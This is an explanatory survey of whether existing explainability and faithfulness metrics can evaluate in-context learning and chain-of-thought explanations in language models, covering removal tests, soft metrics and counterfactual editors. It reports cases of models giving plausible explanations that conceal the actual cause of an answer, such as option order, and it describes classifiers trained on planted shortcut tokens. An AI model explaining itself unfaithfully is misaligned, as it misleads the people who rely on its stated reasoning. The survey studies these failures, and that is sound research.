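# Whether existing explainability metrics can capture in-context learning and chain-of-thought reasoning in language models

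## Explanation metrics, few-shot prompting and step-by-step reasoning

An explanation of an AI model's output is an account of why the model produced it, and an explanation metric scores that account. Researchers designed most of these metrics for text classifiers, which assign a text to one of a few categories. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also learn new tasks from examples in a user's prompt (in-context learning) and write out reasoning before they answer (chain-of-thought reasoning). Researchers disagree about whether the older metrics can score explanations of these two behaviours. Much of the disagreement is about what conditions a classifier metric needs in order to work.

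### Labels and tokens

*Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) treats fine-tuned models and prompted models as separate families for purposes of explanation. Prompted models get their task from the input text. Fine-tuning is extra training that changes a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. To build a sentiment classifier for film reviews, for example, developers usually start from a model such as BERT, which has already learned general patterns of language from unlabelled text. They add a small output layer and fine-tune the result on thousands of labelled reviews. The classifier then takes a review and returns one probability for "positive" and one for "negative".

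A generative model such as GPT-4 has no short list of possible answers. It produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, the system picks one, and the model runs again on the text as it now stands. For a prompt x and an answer of three tokens, the probability of the whole answer is

p(y₁, y₂, y₃ | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · p(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

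Each factor on the right is a classification problem with tens of thousands of classes, and every factor after the one for y₁ depends on text the model generated.

The size of that vocabulary already causes problems for a common tool, the attribution method, which scores each part of the input by its contribution to the output. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave GPT-2 the words "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". Standard attribution methods tend to give the highest score to the word just before the prediction, here "from". This correctly explains why the next word ends in "-ing", but not why the model wrote "barking" rather than "crying". When Yin and Neubig asked about that contrast, the highest score moved to "dog"; when they asked why the model wrote "barking" rather than "walking", it moved to "stop".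 Choosing one word from thousands involves many choices at once, such as part of speech, tense and meaning, and a single set of scores doesn't separate them.

They also checked the scores on pairs of sentences in which a grammatical rule determines which earlier word should matter. Ordinary attribution did not always beat random scores at finding that word, while the contrastive versions did in most cases. The check assumes that the model follows the same rule, which seems likely, but not certain, for simple subject-verb agreement.

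### Learning from the prompt

In-context learning means learning a task from examples in the prompt, without any change to the model's parameters. Each input-output example is called a demonstration, and a prompt with several of them is called a few-shot prompt. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) made the practice famous in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model. They typically gave it 10 to 100 demonstrations, as many as would fit in its context window.

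Here is a short few-shot prompt, from a set of puzzles that Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?*, built to study the behaviour:

```
aa  → aaaa
hh  → hhhh
vvv → vvvvv
i   →
```

The model has to complete the last line. The demonstrations with "a" and "h" are consistent with either adding two letters or doubling the number of letters. The demonstration with "v" rules out doubling, which would have given six letters instead of five. So the answer is "iii", which can't be worked out from the last line alone.

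It is less clear how models use demonstrations in real prompts. Brown and colleagues deliberately left open whether a model learns a task afresh from its demonstrations or recognises one it met in training, and Ye and colleagues point out that a model may answer from prior knowledge without using any demonstration. Yet even the order of the demonstrations can matter a great deal. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier finding that GPT-3's accuracy on a sentiment task ranged from 54.3 percent, close to guessing, to 93.4 percent, depending on that order. An explanation that covered only the review being classified would miss the cause of this variation.

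### Reasoning before the answer

A chain of thought, or chain for short, is the reasoning text a model writes before its answer. Wei and colleagues drew chains out of models by putting worked reasoning into the demonstrations. One of their test questions concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After a demonstration that gave only a bare answer, the model replied 27. After a demonstration that included the steps, it wrote a chain that runs, in condensed form:

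> There were 23 apples at first. Lunch used 20, which left 23 − 20 = 3. Then 6 more arrived, making 3 + 6 = 9. The answer is 9.

Worked demonstrations later became unnecessary. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explicit instructions to generate reasoning steps superseded them.

Because the chain comes first, the model reads it when producing the answer. If z is the chain, the model now draws its answer from p(y | x, z) instead of p(y | x). To test whether the position matters, Wei and colleagues had LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, give its reasoning after the answer on a benchmark of mathematical word problems. Accuracy was about the same as with no reasoning. They also had the model print a row of dots before answering, to see whether the extra computing time alone would help, and accuracy again hardly differed from the baseline.

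So the content of the text before the answer affects the answer, at least on average over that benchmark, though it may have no effect in a given case. Wei and colleagues read 50 of LaMDA's chains that ended in a correct answer and found that 48 were sound and two had reached the right number by coincidence. They call the chain a window that suggests how the model might have arrived at an answer, but say that fully explaining the underlying computation remains an open question.

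### Highlights, afterthoughts and chains

The explanations at issue take three forms, which are easy to compare using an example from *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024). A review describes a product as expensive but high-quality and very useful, and a model predicts that the customer will buy it.

A highlight marks the input words that mattered, here "expensive", "high quality" and "very useful". An attribution method can produce it, or the model itself can when asked. A free-text explanation is prose that the model writes after its answer, such as that it predicted a purchase because the good points outweigh the price. A chain of thought could be the same sentence written before the answer.

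That difference in position matters because language models generate text token by token, so an explanation can influence the answer only if it comes first. Earlier systems mostly put the explanation last. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one such system, WT5, which learned to state its prediction and then append a justification.

Unlike highlights, free-text explanations can also include facts that are not in the input. *Teach Me to Explain* (Wiegreffe and Marasović, 2021) gives the example of a dog running on a track and the claim that the dog is running around its yard. The free-text explanation for why the two conflict is that a race track is not usually in someone's yard. That fact is in neither sentence, so a tester cannot delete a word to see whether the model relied on it.

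### Plausibility and faithfulness

Most later work distinguishes plausibility from faithfulness in the way Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) did in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the reasoning process that produced the model's output. Their follow-up, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020), adds that an explanation can be plausible whether or not the model was right.

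In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) show how much the two can differ. They inserted one of two made-up tokens at a random place in some film reviews and labelled those reviews by the token alone. Classifiers trained on a mixture of these and normal reviews scored close to 100 percent on new reviews with planted tokens. Classifiers trained only on normal reviews scored 50 percent on the same test, which is chance, so the first group must have been using the planted token.

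Now suppose that such a classifier reads a review which calls a film wonderful and also contains the token for "positive". It answers "positive". A highlight on "wonderful" would satisfy almost any reader and would be wrong about the model. A highlight on the meaningless token would baffle the reader and be right. (Perhaps "wonderful" contributed a little too. The experiment establishes what the classifier mainly relied on, not that everything else counted for nothing.)

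Partial cases like this are one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg urge. An explanation simplifies the model it describes, so it will be wrong for some inputs, and requiring perfect faithfulness would rule out every method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adopts this graded view along with the definitions.

Jacovi and Goldberg also insist that tests of faithfulness should not involve human judgement. If people could tell by looking whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning, they would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. They illustrate the practical risk with a judge who consults a program that predicts reoffending and takes its explanation at face value. A convincing but false explanation may be worse in that case than no explanation.

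They acknowledge a weakness in their definition, which is that there is no standard account of what a model's "reasoning process" is or how to compare two of them. Researchers therefore measure properties that should accompany faithfulness, and each measure relies on its own assumptions.

### Four assumptions of the classifier metrics

*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019) assembled a widely used set of metrics for classifier explanations. Some score an explanation's highlighted words by their overlap with the words that human annotators marked. Comprehensiveness measures how far the model's confidence falls when the highlighted words are removed, and sufficiency measures how far it falls when only those words remain. The argument against applying such metrics to language models is that they rest on four assumptions.

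1. The output is one of a few labels. Generation strains this because an answer is a series of choices among tens of thousands of tokens, so there is no single label whose probability a tester can follow.
2. The evidence lies in the single input under classification. In-context learning strains this because the rule that decides the answer may come from a comparison between demonstrations, as it does in the letter puzzle.
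3. The explanation stands apart from the computation it explains. A chain of thought strains this because the model reads the chain on its way to the answer, so a change to the explanation can change the very thing it was supposed to explain.
4. A reference explanation exists, against which to check the one on offer. Both behaviours strain this because it is generally unclear which demonstration influenced a model most, and because, as Agarwal and colleagues note, different explanations of one answer can be equally valid.

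These difficulties strain the existing metrics but are not enough to show that they are useless. No single metric needs all four. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use no human reference, and a few-shot prompt that asks for "positive" or "negative" still has, for practical purposes, two labels. Some of the difficulties also have workarounds. *TextGenSHAP* (2023) notes that many researchers treat generation as classification of the first token the model produces, which is crude but keeps the old formulas usable. Yin and Neubig's contrasts reduce the vocabulary to two candidates. Ye and colleagues add up the token scores within each demonstration to get one score per demonstration. Planting evidence, as in the film reviews, supplies a reference where none exists naturally, but it makes the task artificial.

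Doubts about existing metrics are close to a consensus when the explanations are free text. Zhao and colleagues hold that the classifier metrics cannot apply directly to such explanations, because prose rarely has a simple relationship to the words of the input. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*. This objection doesn't extend to highlights over a few-shot prompt, which researchers can still test by deleting the marked words and observing what the model does.

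## Whether an explanation convinces people

Researchers usually measure the plausibility of a classifier's explanation by its overlap with the words that annotators marked as support for the label.

### Overlap with human highlights

DeYoung and colleagues included three measures of this kind in ERASER. Suppose an annotator marks "superb and deeply moving" in a review that says "the acting is superb and deeply moving", and an attribution method marks "acting is superb and deeply". The two highlights share three words.

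- **Token F1** combines precision, the share of the method's words that the annotator also marked (3/5), with recall, the share of the annotator's words that the method found (3/4). It is their harmonic mean: 2 × 0.6 × 0.75 / (0.6 + 0.75) ≈ 0.67.
- **Intersection over union** divides the number of shared words by the number that either party marked, which gives 3/6 = 0.5. ERASER counts a highlight as a match only if this ratio exceeds 0.5, so this one earns nothing.
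- **Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC)** suits methods that give every word a graded score. The tester moves a cut-off through the scores, plots precision against recall at each point and takes the area under the curve. A value of 1 means that every word the annotator marked outranks every word the annotator left unmarked.

The measures can rank explanations differently. *Disagreeing Rationales* (Muscato, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training hate-speech classifiers. One version scored 0.504 on token F1 and 0.745 on AUPRC, while a variant scored slightly higher on token F1 (0.534) but far lower on AUPRC (0.239).

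People also disagree about which text to highlight. In the English hate speech dataset that Muscato and colleagues used, agreement between annotators' highlights was only 0.49, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. A majority vote combines the highlights into a single reference and hides this disagreement. Hate speech is a contentious subject, and agreement is higher in other datasets. DeYoung and colleagues report 0.62 to 0.85 on a similar scale, Cohen's kappa.

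These metrics can be applied to prompted language models if the model answers with a label and highlights part of the text as its explanation. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (2024) used Cohen's kappa to compare models' highlights with human ones. Agreement was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 for sentiment in English, but only 0.12 to 0.24 for judging whether evidence supports a claim.

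A low score is hard to interpret because the explanation may be poor, or it may correctly show that the model used different words from the ones people would use. DeYoung and colleagues found signs of this problem on film reviews. Attention, which takes importance from the network's internal weights, matched human highlights better than LIME, which fits a simple model to the network's responses to altered text (AUPRC of 0.417 against 0.280). But deleting the words that LIME chose lowered the classifier's confidence more, by 0.187 against 0.129. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) applied automatic tests of faithfulness to human highlights on six datasets and found that these can fail too.

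### A reference for chains and demonstrations

The cafeteria problem from the previous section has more than one good solution. The model subtracted 20 from 23 and added 6. It could also have calculated that the cafeteria used 14 more apples than it bought, and subtracted 14 from 23. A metric that measured overlap with the first solution would give the second a lower score, even though it is just as good. According to *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026), most reasoning problems allow many solution paths.

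A tester can avoid the problem by checking each step, for example by verifying the arithmetic or running a formal proof through a proof checker. This works for any valid derivation, but it measures whether the reasoning is sound, which *Measuring AI Reasoning* distinguishes from the reasoning's quality as an explanation.

Annotators can highlight the words that persuaded them in a film review because they do the task themselves. They can't report which demonstrations taught them the task, because they already know what a positive review looks like and don't learn it from six labelled examples. They could mark the demonstrations most similar to the new review, but that would be a guess about the model. The letter puzzle is an exception, since the demonstration with "v" can be identified by logic. Even there, the reference shows what a good solver would need, and the model may have done something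 else.

### Readable, correct, useful and faithful

People may approve of a chain of thought because it reads well, because its steps are correct, or because it helps them or another model. It can have any of these qualities without being faithful.

Agarwal and colleagues give an example of readable text that misleads. A model has to choose whether "David Silva took a throw in" is (A) implausible or (B) plausible as a sentence about football. It picks B, with the explanation that throw-ins are common in football. When the options are swapped, it picks B again, which now means "implausible", with the explanation that midfielders like Silva don't usually take throws. Either explanation might satisfy a reader who saw only that one. But only the order of the options changed, so the order (or chance, if the system picks words at random) must have caused the switch from "plausible" to "implausible",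 and neither explanation mentions it.

Correctness is also a separate property. If a model recalls the answer to the apple problem from its training data and then writes out flawless arithmetic that played no part in producing it, the chain is correct but unfaithful. A chain can also be faithful but incorrect, as when a model miscalculates 23 − 20 as 4, adds 6 and answers 10 because of that error.

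*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) distinguishes several parts of correctness: whether a step agrees with the facts in the question, whether it follows logically, and whether the chain leaves out a step that a reader needs. The survey also cites a finding that, on a set of olympiad-level mathematics problems, 51.8 percent of the solutions with correct answers contained a faulty step.

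In *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) tested whether reasoning chains need to be correct to be useful for training. They fine-tuned small models on questions paired with chains that named the type of question and the relevant fact. In one version, they made both wrong but kept the final answer correct. After training on these wrong chains, Qwen3-1.7B correctly answered 63.9 percent of questions about events that overlap in time, compared with 52.9 percent after training on correct chains and 60.3 percent after training without chains. Wrong chains are not generally better, though, since on a set of web-search questions accuracy was 26.3 percent with correct chains and 20.3 percent with wrong ones.

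In one of their examples, a Llama model trained on wrong chains of thought was asked where else a man worked while he was at a certain university in 1965 and 1966. It cited his job at an air force college in 1959 as the fact it needed, and then correctly named a museum in Armenia, which can't be inferred from that chain.

In most of the models that Bhambri and colleagues tried, training on long reasoning chains from DeepSeek R1 gave the highest accuracy, but human readers liked those chains least. Readers rated how well the reasoning helped them understand the model's conclusion, giving R1's chains 3.31 out of 5 and the short rule-generated ones 4.86. Each type of chain had 25 raters, who saw five fixed examples. The raters also answered questions under the heading "faithfulness", about whether the reasoning had gaps and whether it agreed with the passage. Readers can judge those things without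 knowing anything about the model, so the answers measure plausibility rather than faithfulness.

### A score for free text

Free-text explanations have no highlights to compare, so Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025), in *LExT*, compare them with a text that an expert wrote. Their score combines plausibility P and faithfulness F, each between 0 and 1:

LExT = 2PF / (P + F)

The LExT score is another harmonic mean, so it stays low if either plausibility or faithfulness is low. On a dataset about treating pain, Gemma had the highest plausibility of six models, at 0.79, but its faithfulness was 0.23, so its LExT score was only 0.36.

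P is the average of correctness and consistency. Correctness is calculated from the similarity between numerical representations of the model's text and the expert's. Similarity alone is unreliable. A blank explanation scored 0.31 against one reference, and gibberish that mentioned a software lesson scored 0.88 against an expert's account of rib fractures. Shailya and colleagues therefore multiply the similarity by a weight that depends on how many of the model's medical terms the expert also used, which reduced the gibberish's score to 0. Other fields would need their own way of identifying important terms.

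Consistency is more of a problem. It equals 1 minus the variance of the similarity scores when the tester repeats or rephrases the prompt. Those scores lie between 0 and 1, so their variance is at most 0.25 and consistency can't fall below 0.75. In one reported case, similarity fell from 0.87 on the first run to 0.32 on the fifth, by which time the text was nonsense. If the three runs between had stayed at 0.87, consistency would still have been about 0.95. All six models scored at least 0.96. Meditron, a medical model that often wrote dialogue instead of answering, had a correctness of only 0.33 on the pain dataset, but its consistency of 0.99 raised its plausibility to 0.66.

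F averages three tests:

1. A larger model writes questions from the explanation, and the original model judges whether the explanation answers them.
2. The larger model rewrites the explanation to support the opposite answer, and the tester sees whether the original model switches.
3. The tester removes keywords that the model named as important and sees whether it now replies that it lacks the information.

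The first test compares the explanation only with itself, so a fluent false explanation could pass. The other two tests examine the model's behaviour. LExT could score a chain of thought only against an expert's version, which again raises the problem that an answer can have multiple derivations.

### Explanations inside demonstrations

Measuring an explanation's usefulness doesn't require a reference explanation. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) gave four models prompts with six demonstrations, added an explanation to each demonstration and recorded how accuracy changed on six datasets.

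Explanations from an outside model often helped most. On a sarcasm task, explanations by OpenAI's o3-mini raised average accuracy from 0.587 to 0.814, whereas the models' own explanations lowered it to 0.556. But on e-SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, o3-mini's explanations lowered accuracy from 0.724 to 0.608. The content of the explanations mattered to some extent. Accuracy was about 0.10 lower on average when GPT-4o-mini's explanations were shuffled among the demonstrations than when the demonstrations had matching explanations chosen by a faithfulness score.

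The gains on the sarcasm task did not depend on faithfulness, because o3-mini wrote the explanations and they do not describe how another model reached its answer. Dhaini and colleagues also tested whether faithful explanations help more than unfaithful ones. They ranked the models' own explanations by two faithfulness metrics, one of them from LExT, and compared the top and bottom of each ranking with a random choice. The most faithful explanations raised accuracy by about 0.01 on average, and the least faithful lowered it by 0.035 to 0.041.

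Much of this small difference comes from one dataset of arithmetic word problems. Without it, the average gain under LExT's metric disappears, and the explanations that the other metric ranked as least faithful raise accuracy by about 0.03. The two metrics also classified about half of the explanations differently, perhaps partly because the comparison counted only the top quarter of LExT's scores as faithful.

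The experiment has a deeper problem as a test of faithfulness. Dhaini and colleagues used questions the model had originally got wrong as demonstrations, and had it explain the correct answer instead of its own. This makes sense if the aim is to teach the task, but the resulting text can't explain why the model answered as it did, however well it scores.

### When the request changes the answer

Asking for an explanation can alter the behaviour that the explanation is supposed to describe. Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone*, studied four multimodal models, which take images as well as text. Each model saw a few labelled images and classified a new one. It had to give either the label alone or the label with an ordinary explanation, a list of visual features, a set of if-then rules or a set of axioms in a formal logic. Average accuracy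 fell steadily in that order, from 93.8 percent with the label alone to 90.1 percent with the axioms.

Most of the drop is due to one model, Qwen3 VL 8B, which fell from 95.1 percent to 83.0 percent. The other three changed by two points or less, and one improved slightly. An ordinary explanation made almost no difference to the average. So the experiment doesn't show that explaining generally makes models worse. Chains of thought often make them better.

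The experiment does show that asking for an explanation can change the model's answer, since the images were the same in every condition. If Qwen labels a flower correctly when asked only for a label, but incorrectly when also asked for axioms, the axioms can at best explain the incorrect answer. Someone who wants to understand the label-only answer should check that the model gives the same answer when asked for an explanation before using that explanation to interpret it.

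### The case for plausibility metrics

The same experiment provides some support for judging explanations by how good they seem. A separate model rated each explanation on nine qualities, including whether it named features that distinguish the chosen class from the alternatives. Higher ratings on that quality were associated with correct answers in every format, with a rank correlation of 0.30 to 0.35 for the three less formal formats and 0.21 for the axioms (1 would be a perfect match). A low rating could therefore help someone decide which answers to double-check. But the rating is evidence about whether the answer is correct, not about how the model reached it. It is hard to find true distinguishing features that support a wrong label, whatever caused the error. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues also saw a model identify a flower correctly while miscounting its petals.

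Human highlights are more informative when an explanation is already guaranteed to be faithful. ERASER includes systems in which one component extracts a snippet and a second classifies the text from that snippet alone, so DeYoung and colleagues treat the snippets as faithful and report only their agreement with people. One such system scored 0.81 on token F1 for fact-checking but 0.13 for yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages. The low score shows that the system answers those questions using evidence people wouldn't have chosen. A chain of thought has no such guarantee, because the model can still read the question when it produces the answer.

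Sometimes plausibility is also what the user needs. A student who asks how to solve 2x + 5 = 15 wants correct steps that are easy to follow, and how the model itself got 5 hardly matters. Agarwal and colleagues argue that the right priority depends on the application, and that a doctor using a model to help with a diagnosis needs faithful explanations. They also cite evidence that people rely too much on a model's explanations even when these are wrong, so a doctor has reason to be careful with an explanation supported only by a high plausibility score.

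## What happens when input words are removed

To find out whether a model relied on certain words, a tester can remove them, run the model again and compare the two outputs. This meets Jacovi and Goldberg's requirement that the test not depend on human judgement of the explanation. However, the second output is hard to interpret because the model produced it from a text that no one would write.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

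DeYoung and colleagues express the two metrics as differences in confidence. Let x be the input, r the highlighted words and y the label that the classifier chose when it read the whole input. Then

comprehensiveness = p(y | x) − p(y | x without r)

sufficiency = p(y | x) − p(y | r alone)

Suppose a classifier labels a film review "positive" with a confidence of 0.90, and the highlight is the single word "excellent". Without that word the confidence is 0.30, and with that word alone it is 0.85. Comprehensiveness is 0.90 − 0.30 = 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.90 − 0.85 = 0.05. Both are good scores for the highlight. Lower sufficiency is better, despite the name, because it means the classifier lost less confidence when the rest of the review was removed.

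The two metrics can disagree. Suppose the review also calls the film "superb", and the confidence is still 0.88 when only "excellent" is removed. Comprehensiveness is now 0.02, although "excellent" alone still produces a confidence of 0.85. The low score correctly indicates that the highlight left out some of the evidence, but it doesn't show that "excellent" had no influence, because the model may have used the word even though it could do without it.

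Both metrics also depend on the length of the highlight. A highlight that covered the entire review would have a perfect sufficiency of 0 but tell the reader nothing. For attribution methods, DeYoung and colleagues therefore control the length, either by taking as many top-scoring words as annotators marked on average in that dataset or by averaging the results for the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 percent of tokens. They also report results for random scores, since removing almost any words may weaken the model's prediction. On film reviews, random scores had a comprehensiveness of 0.058, less than a third of LIME's, and a sufficiency of 0.330, compared with 0.093 for LIME.

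### The objection about unnatural text

If a tester deletes "excellent" from "The acting is excellent throughout", the model reads "The acting is throughout". Its confidence may fall because it has lost the evidence, or because the sentence is broken. The broken sentence is out-of-distribution, meaning it is unlike the text the model was trained on. Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, argue that a model is unlikely to use the same reasoning on the broken sentence as on the original, so its response to the broken sentence can be misleading about how it processes the original.

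A hypothetical classifier might judge grammatical reviews by their adjectives but label anything ungrammatical "negative". If an explanation of a positive label highlighted the word "is", it would score high on comprehensiveness, because deleting the verb makes the sentence ungrammatical and flips the label, even though the classifier called the review positive because of its adjectives.

The reply is that removal is still a real intervention on the model, because the second output is what the model actually produces from the shortened input. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) similarly describes its removal tests as a check on whether the selected text functionally alters the output. Deleting "is" does change the imaginary classifier's answer, which matters to anyone who plans to use it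 on badly transcribed reviews.

This reply is right, but it supports only a claim about how the model responds to the shortened text. Explaining the original answer also requires assuming that removing a word shows what the word was doing in the full text, and that assumption becomes less safe as the shortened text becomes stranger. Comparing with random removal helps only if both kinds of removal leave the text about equally strange.

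### From a label to a whole vocabulary

Zhao and Aletras tried a milder alternative to deleting tokens. A language model converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and they set a random selection of those numbers to zero. In their version of comprehensiveness, a token's importance score is the probability of zeroing each of its numbers, so a token with a score of 0.9 loses each number with a probability of 0.9. In their version of sufficiency, the score is the probability of keeping each number. This uses all the scores, so two attribution methods that choose the same top words but weight them differently no longer tie.

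It isn't obvious that a half-erased vector is any more natural than a missing word, and Zhao and Aletras give only indirect evidence that it is. Across four classification datasets, soft comprehensiveness ranked a real attribution method's scores above random ones in 52.9 percent of comparisons, slightly better than chance, against 39.4 percent for ordinary comprehensiveness. *EvalxNLP* (Dhaini, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) nevertheless chose the soft metrics over the ordinary ones for its benchmarking toolkit, which still covers only text classification.

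For generated text, *ReAGent* (Zhao and Shan, 2024) first tried measuring the probability of the token the model had generated, instead of the probability of a label. Because that token competes with the whole vocabulary, its probability was so sensitive that masking often reduced it almost to zero, whatever explanation was being tested. The measured fall was then close to the token's original probability and depended little on which words the tester had masked.

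They therefore compare the model's probabilities for the entire vocabulary before and after masking. If P and Q are the two sets of probabilities, the Hellinger distance between them is

H(P, Q) = √( ½ · Σᵢ (√pᵢ − √qᵢ)² )

The Hellinger distance is 0 if masking changes nothing and 1 if no token has a non-zero probability both before and after masking. In one of Zhao and Shan's prompts, a traveller arrives in Tennessee, mentions a call with her husband and says she is staying in her favourite city, which the model names as Nashville. Suppose for simplicity that the model considered only two tokens, "Nashville" with a probability of 0.64 and "Memphis" with 0.36, and that masking swapped the two values. The square roots of the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.6, so each token's square root changes by 0.2 and contributes 0.2² = 0.04. The distance is therefore √(½ × 0.08) = 0.2.

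The full procedure for one generated token is as follows.

1. Run the model on the full prompt and record its probabilities.
2. Run it with every token vector set to zero, and call the distance from the original probabilities D₀.
3. Mask the tokens in proportion to their scores, and call the distance D(removed).
4. Keep the tokens in proportion to their scores, and call the distance D(kept).
5. Calculate the soft normalised comprehensiveness (Soft-NC) and sufficiency (Soft-NS):

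Soft-NC = D(removed) / D₀

Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D(kept)) / D₀

If D₀ is 0.80, D(removed) is 0.72 and D(kept) is 0.20, then Soft-NC is 0.90 and Soft-NS is 0.75. Higher values are better for both, unlike with the original sufficiency, where lower is better. For longer texts, Zhao and Shan save computation by repeating the calculation only at every fifth token, and they average the results.

The ReAGent paper compares its attribution method with seven established ones on six models with up to 6.7 billion parameters. ReAGent replaces some of the prompt's words with another model's guesses and measures how far the probability of the generated token falls. It was the only method that consistently beat random scores.

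*Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) adds Soft-NC and Soft-NS to get a single faithfulness score. On six newer models, the paper's own method, also called Noiser, had the highest average score on all three tasks. The method adds random noise to each token's vector, but only up to the point where the model's prediction would change. This limit is meant to keep the inputs from becoming too strange. Soft-NC and Soft-NS, which were used to score the method, have no such limit.

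Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also gave the top-scoring half of the words to a separate, larger model and checked whether it could complete the sentence. This tests whether the words are sufficient for the second model. A knowledgeable model could guess that the missing sport is basketball from the name "LeBron James" alone, whatever words the original model had used.

### Scores that are high on average

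Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, found that the soft metrics unfairly favor attribution methods whose scores are high on average. Suppose a prompt has three words and one method scores them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The sufficiency test uses these scores as the probabilities of keeping each word, so the model receives 60 percent of the words on average. If another method scores the same words 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15, the ranking is identical, but the model receives only 30 percent of the words on average.

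The method with larger scores has an advantage in both tests, even though it has not identified anything that the other method missed. It keeps twice as much text when the aim is to preserve the output and removes twice as much when the aim is to disturb it.

The effect was large when Huang and Chan applied the original metrics to film reviews and a Llama model. Random scores kept 80 words on average, while four gradient-based methods kept about 20. Random scores also had a Soft-NS of 0.132, higher than any of the six established methods in the comparison, the best of which reached 0.089.

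Their correction fixes the expected share of words, π, and raises every score to whatever power α makes the average equal to π. If π is 0.3 in the example, the smaller scores stay as they are because they already average 0.3. The larger ones need a power of about 3.4, which turns them into roughly 0.70, 0.18 and 0.02. For sufficiency, π is the share of words kept, and for comprehensiveness it is the share removed. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95, average over 15 random maskings each time, and use the area under the resulting curve as the final score.

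The correction equalises the amount of text but not the pattern. The adjusted scores of 0.70, 0.18 and 0.02 are much more concentrated on the top word than 0.45, 0.30 and 0.15, even though the original sets differed only in scale, so the two methods can still get different results. This suits Huang and Chan, who want scores to behave like calibrated probabilities of importance, but the corrected metric is a poor choice for someone who cares only about the ranking.

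With the correction, all the established methods beat random scores on sufficiency for both models tested, averaged over five datasets. But on comprehensiveness, several methods did no better than random scores, and random scores did best for one of the models on short film reviews. Methods also tended to beat random scores only when π was above 0.5. Huang and Chan can't tell whether this is because the models need a lot of context to do the task or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order.

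ReAGent did slightly worse than random on average comprehensiveness for one model. But Huang and Chan limited it to 32 steps to reduce computation, while Zhao and Shan had allowed at least a thousand, so this isn't a fair test of the earlier result.

The reported Soft-NC scores also suggest that unnatural inputs are still a problem. Soft-NC could not exceed 1 if blanking the whole prompt always changed the output the most. But on yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia passages, one model's summary scores were above 1.5 for every method, including the random one. Removing part of the prompt changed the output more than removing all of it, which makes little sense if the metric measures lost information.

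Huang and Chan acknowledge that masked vectors may differ from those of natural text. Masking one word can also change how much the model draws on the others, which is set by a mechanism called attention. One of their variants therefore freezes the attention pattern from the original prompt, so that masking affects only the content that each word supplies.

### Replacing words instead of deleting them

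In *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024) avoided broken sentences by using a second language model, the editor, to replace the highlighted words with new ones. They trained the editor to restore missing words in labelled texts, so that it learned to fill gaps with words that fit a given label.

The tester blanks out the top-scoring 10 percent of tokens and has the editor fill the gaps to fit a different label. If the model under test doesn't change its answer, the tester blanks out 20 percent, and so on up to 50 percent. The attribution method that needs the fewest changes counts as the most faithful.

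Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also measured how strange the altered texts were, counting a text as out-of-distribution if the model under test gave it a lower probability than it gave 99 percent of the originals. The table shows their results for short film reviews and two versions of Gemma 2B, one fine-tuned on the task and one trained to follow instructions in general. The ranges cover three attribution methods.

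| What happens to the chosen words | Out-of-distribution texts, fine-tuned model | Out-of-distribution texts, instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| An editor replaces them | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |
| The tester deletes them | 0.3–2.3% | 19.9–81.4% |
| A placeholder token replaces them | 0.0–1.8% | 93.3–99.8% |

The objection to deletion is therefore much more serious for models that get their task from a prompt than for the fine-tuned classifiers the metrics were designed for. (The gap may be somewhat exaggerated. Fine-tuning can make a model less sensitive to odd text, and each model acted as the judge of its own inputs.)

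After deletion, the share of texts that were out-of-distribution ranged from 19.9 percent when a simple gradient method chose the words to 81.4 percent when KernelSHAP, a method based on game theory, chose them. A deletion test would therefore not have compared these two methods on equal terms, and a random baseline would not necessarily have corrected for the difference. For the fine-tuned model, the attribution methods ranked similarly however the text was altered. For the instruction-tuned model, the rankings agreed well only when editors supplied the replacements.

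But replacing a word tests something different from removing it. Suppose an attribution method highlights "truly" in "The film is truly excellent". An editor set up to make the review negative can replace "truly" with "not". The answer flips, and the method gets credit for finding an important word, although "truly" hardly mattered. The flip came from adding "not", which would have had the same effect wherever the grammar allowed it. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh mention a similar risk, that the editor may exploit shortcuts in the model under test.

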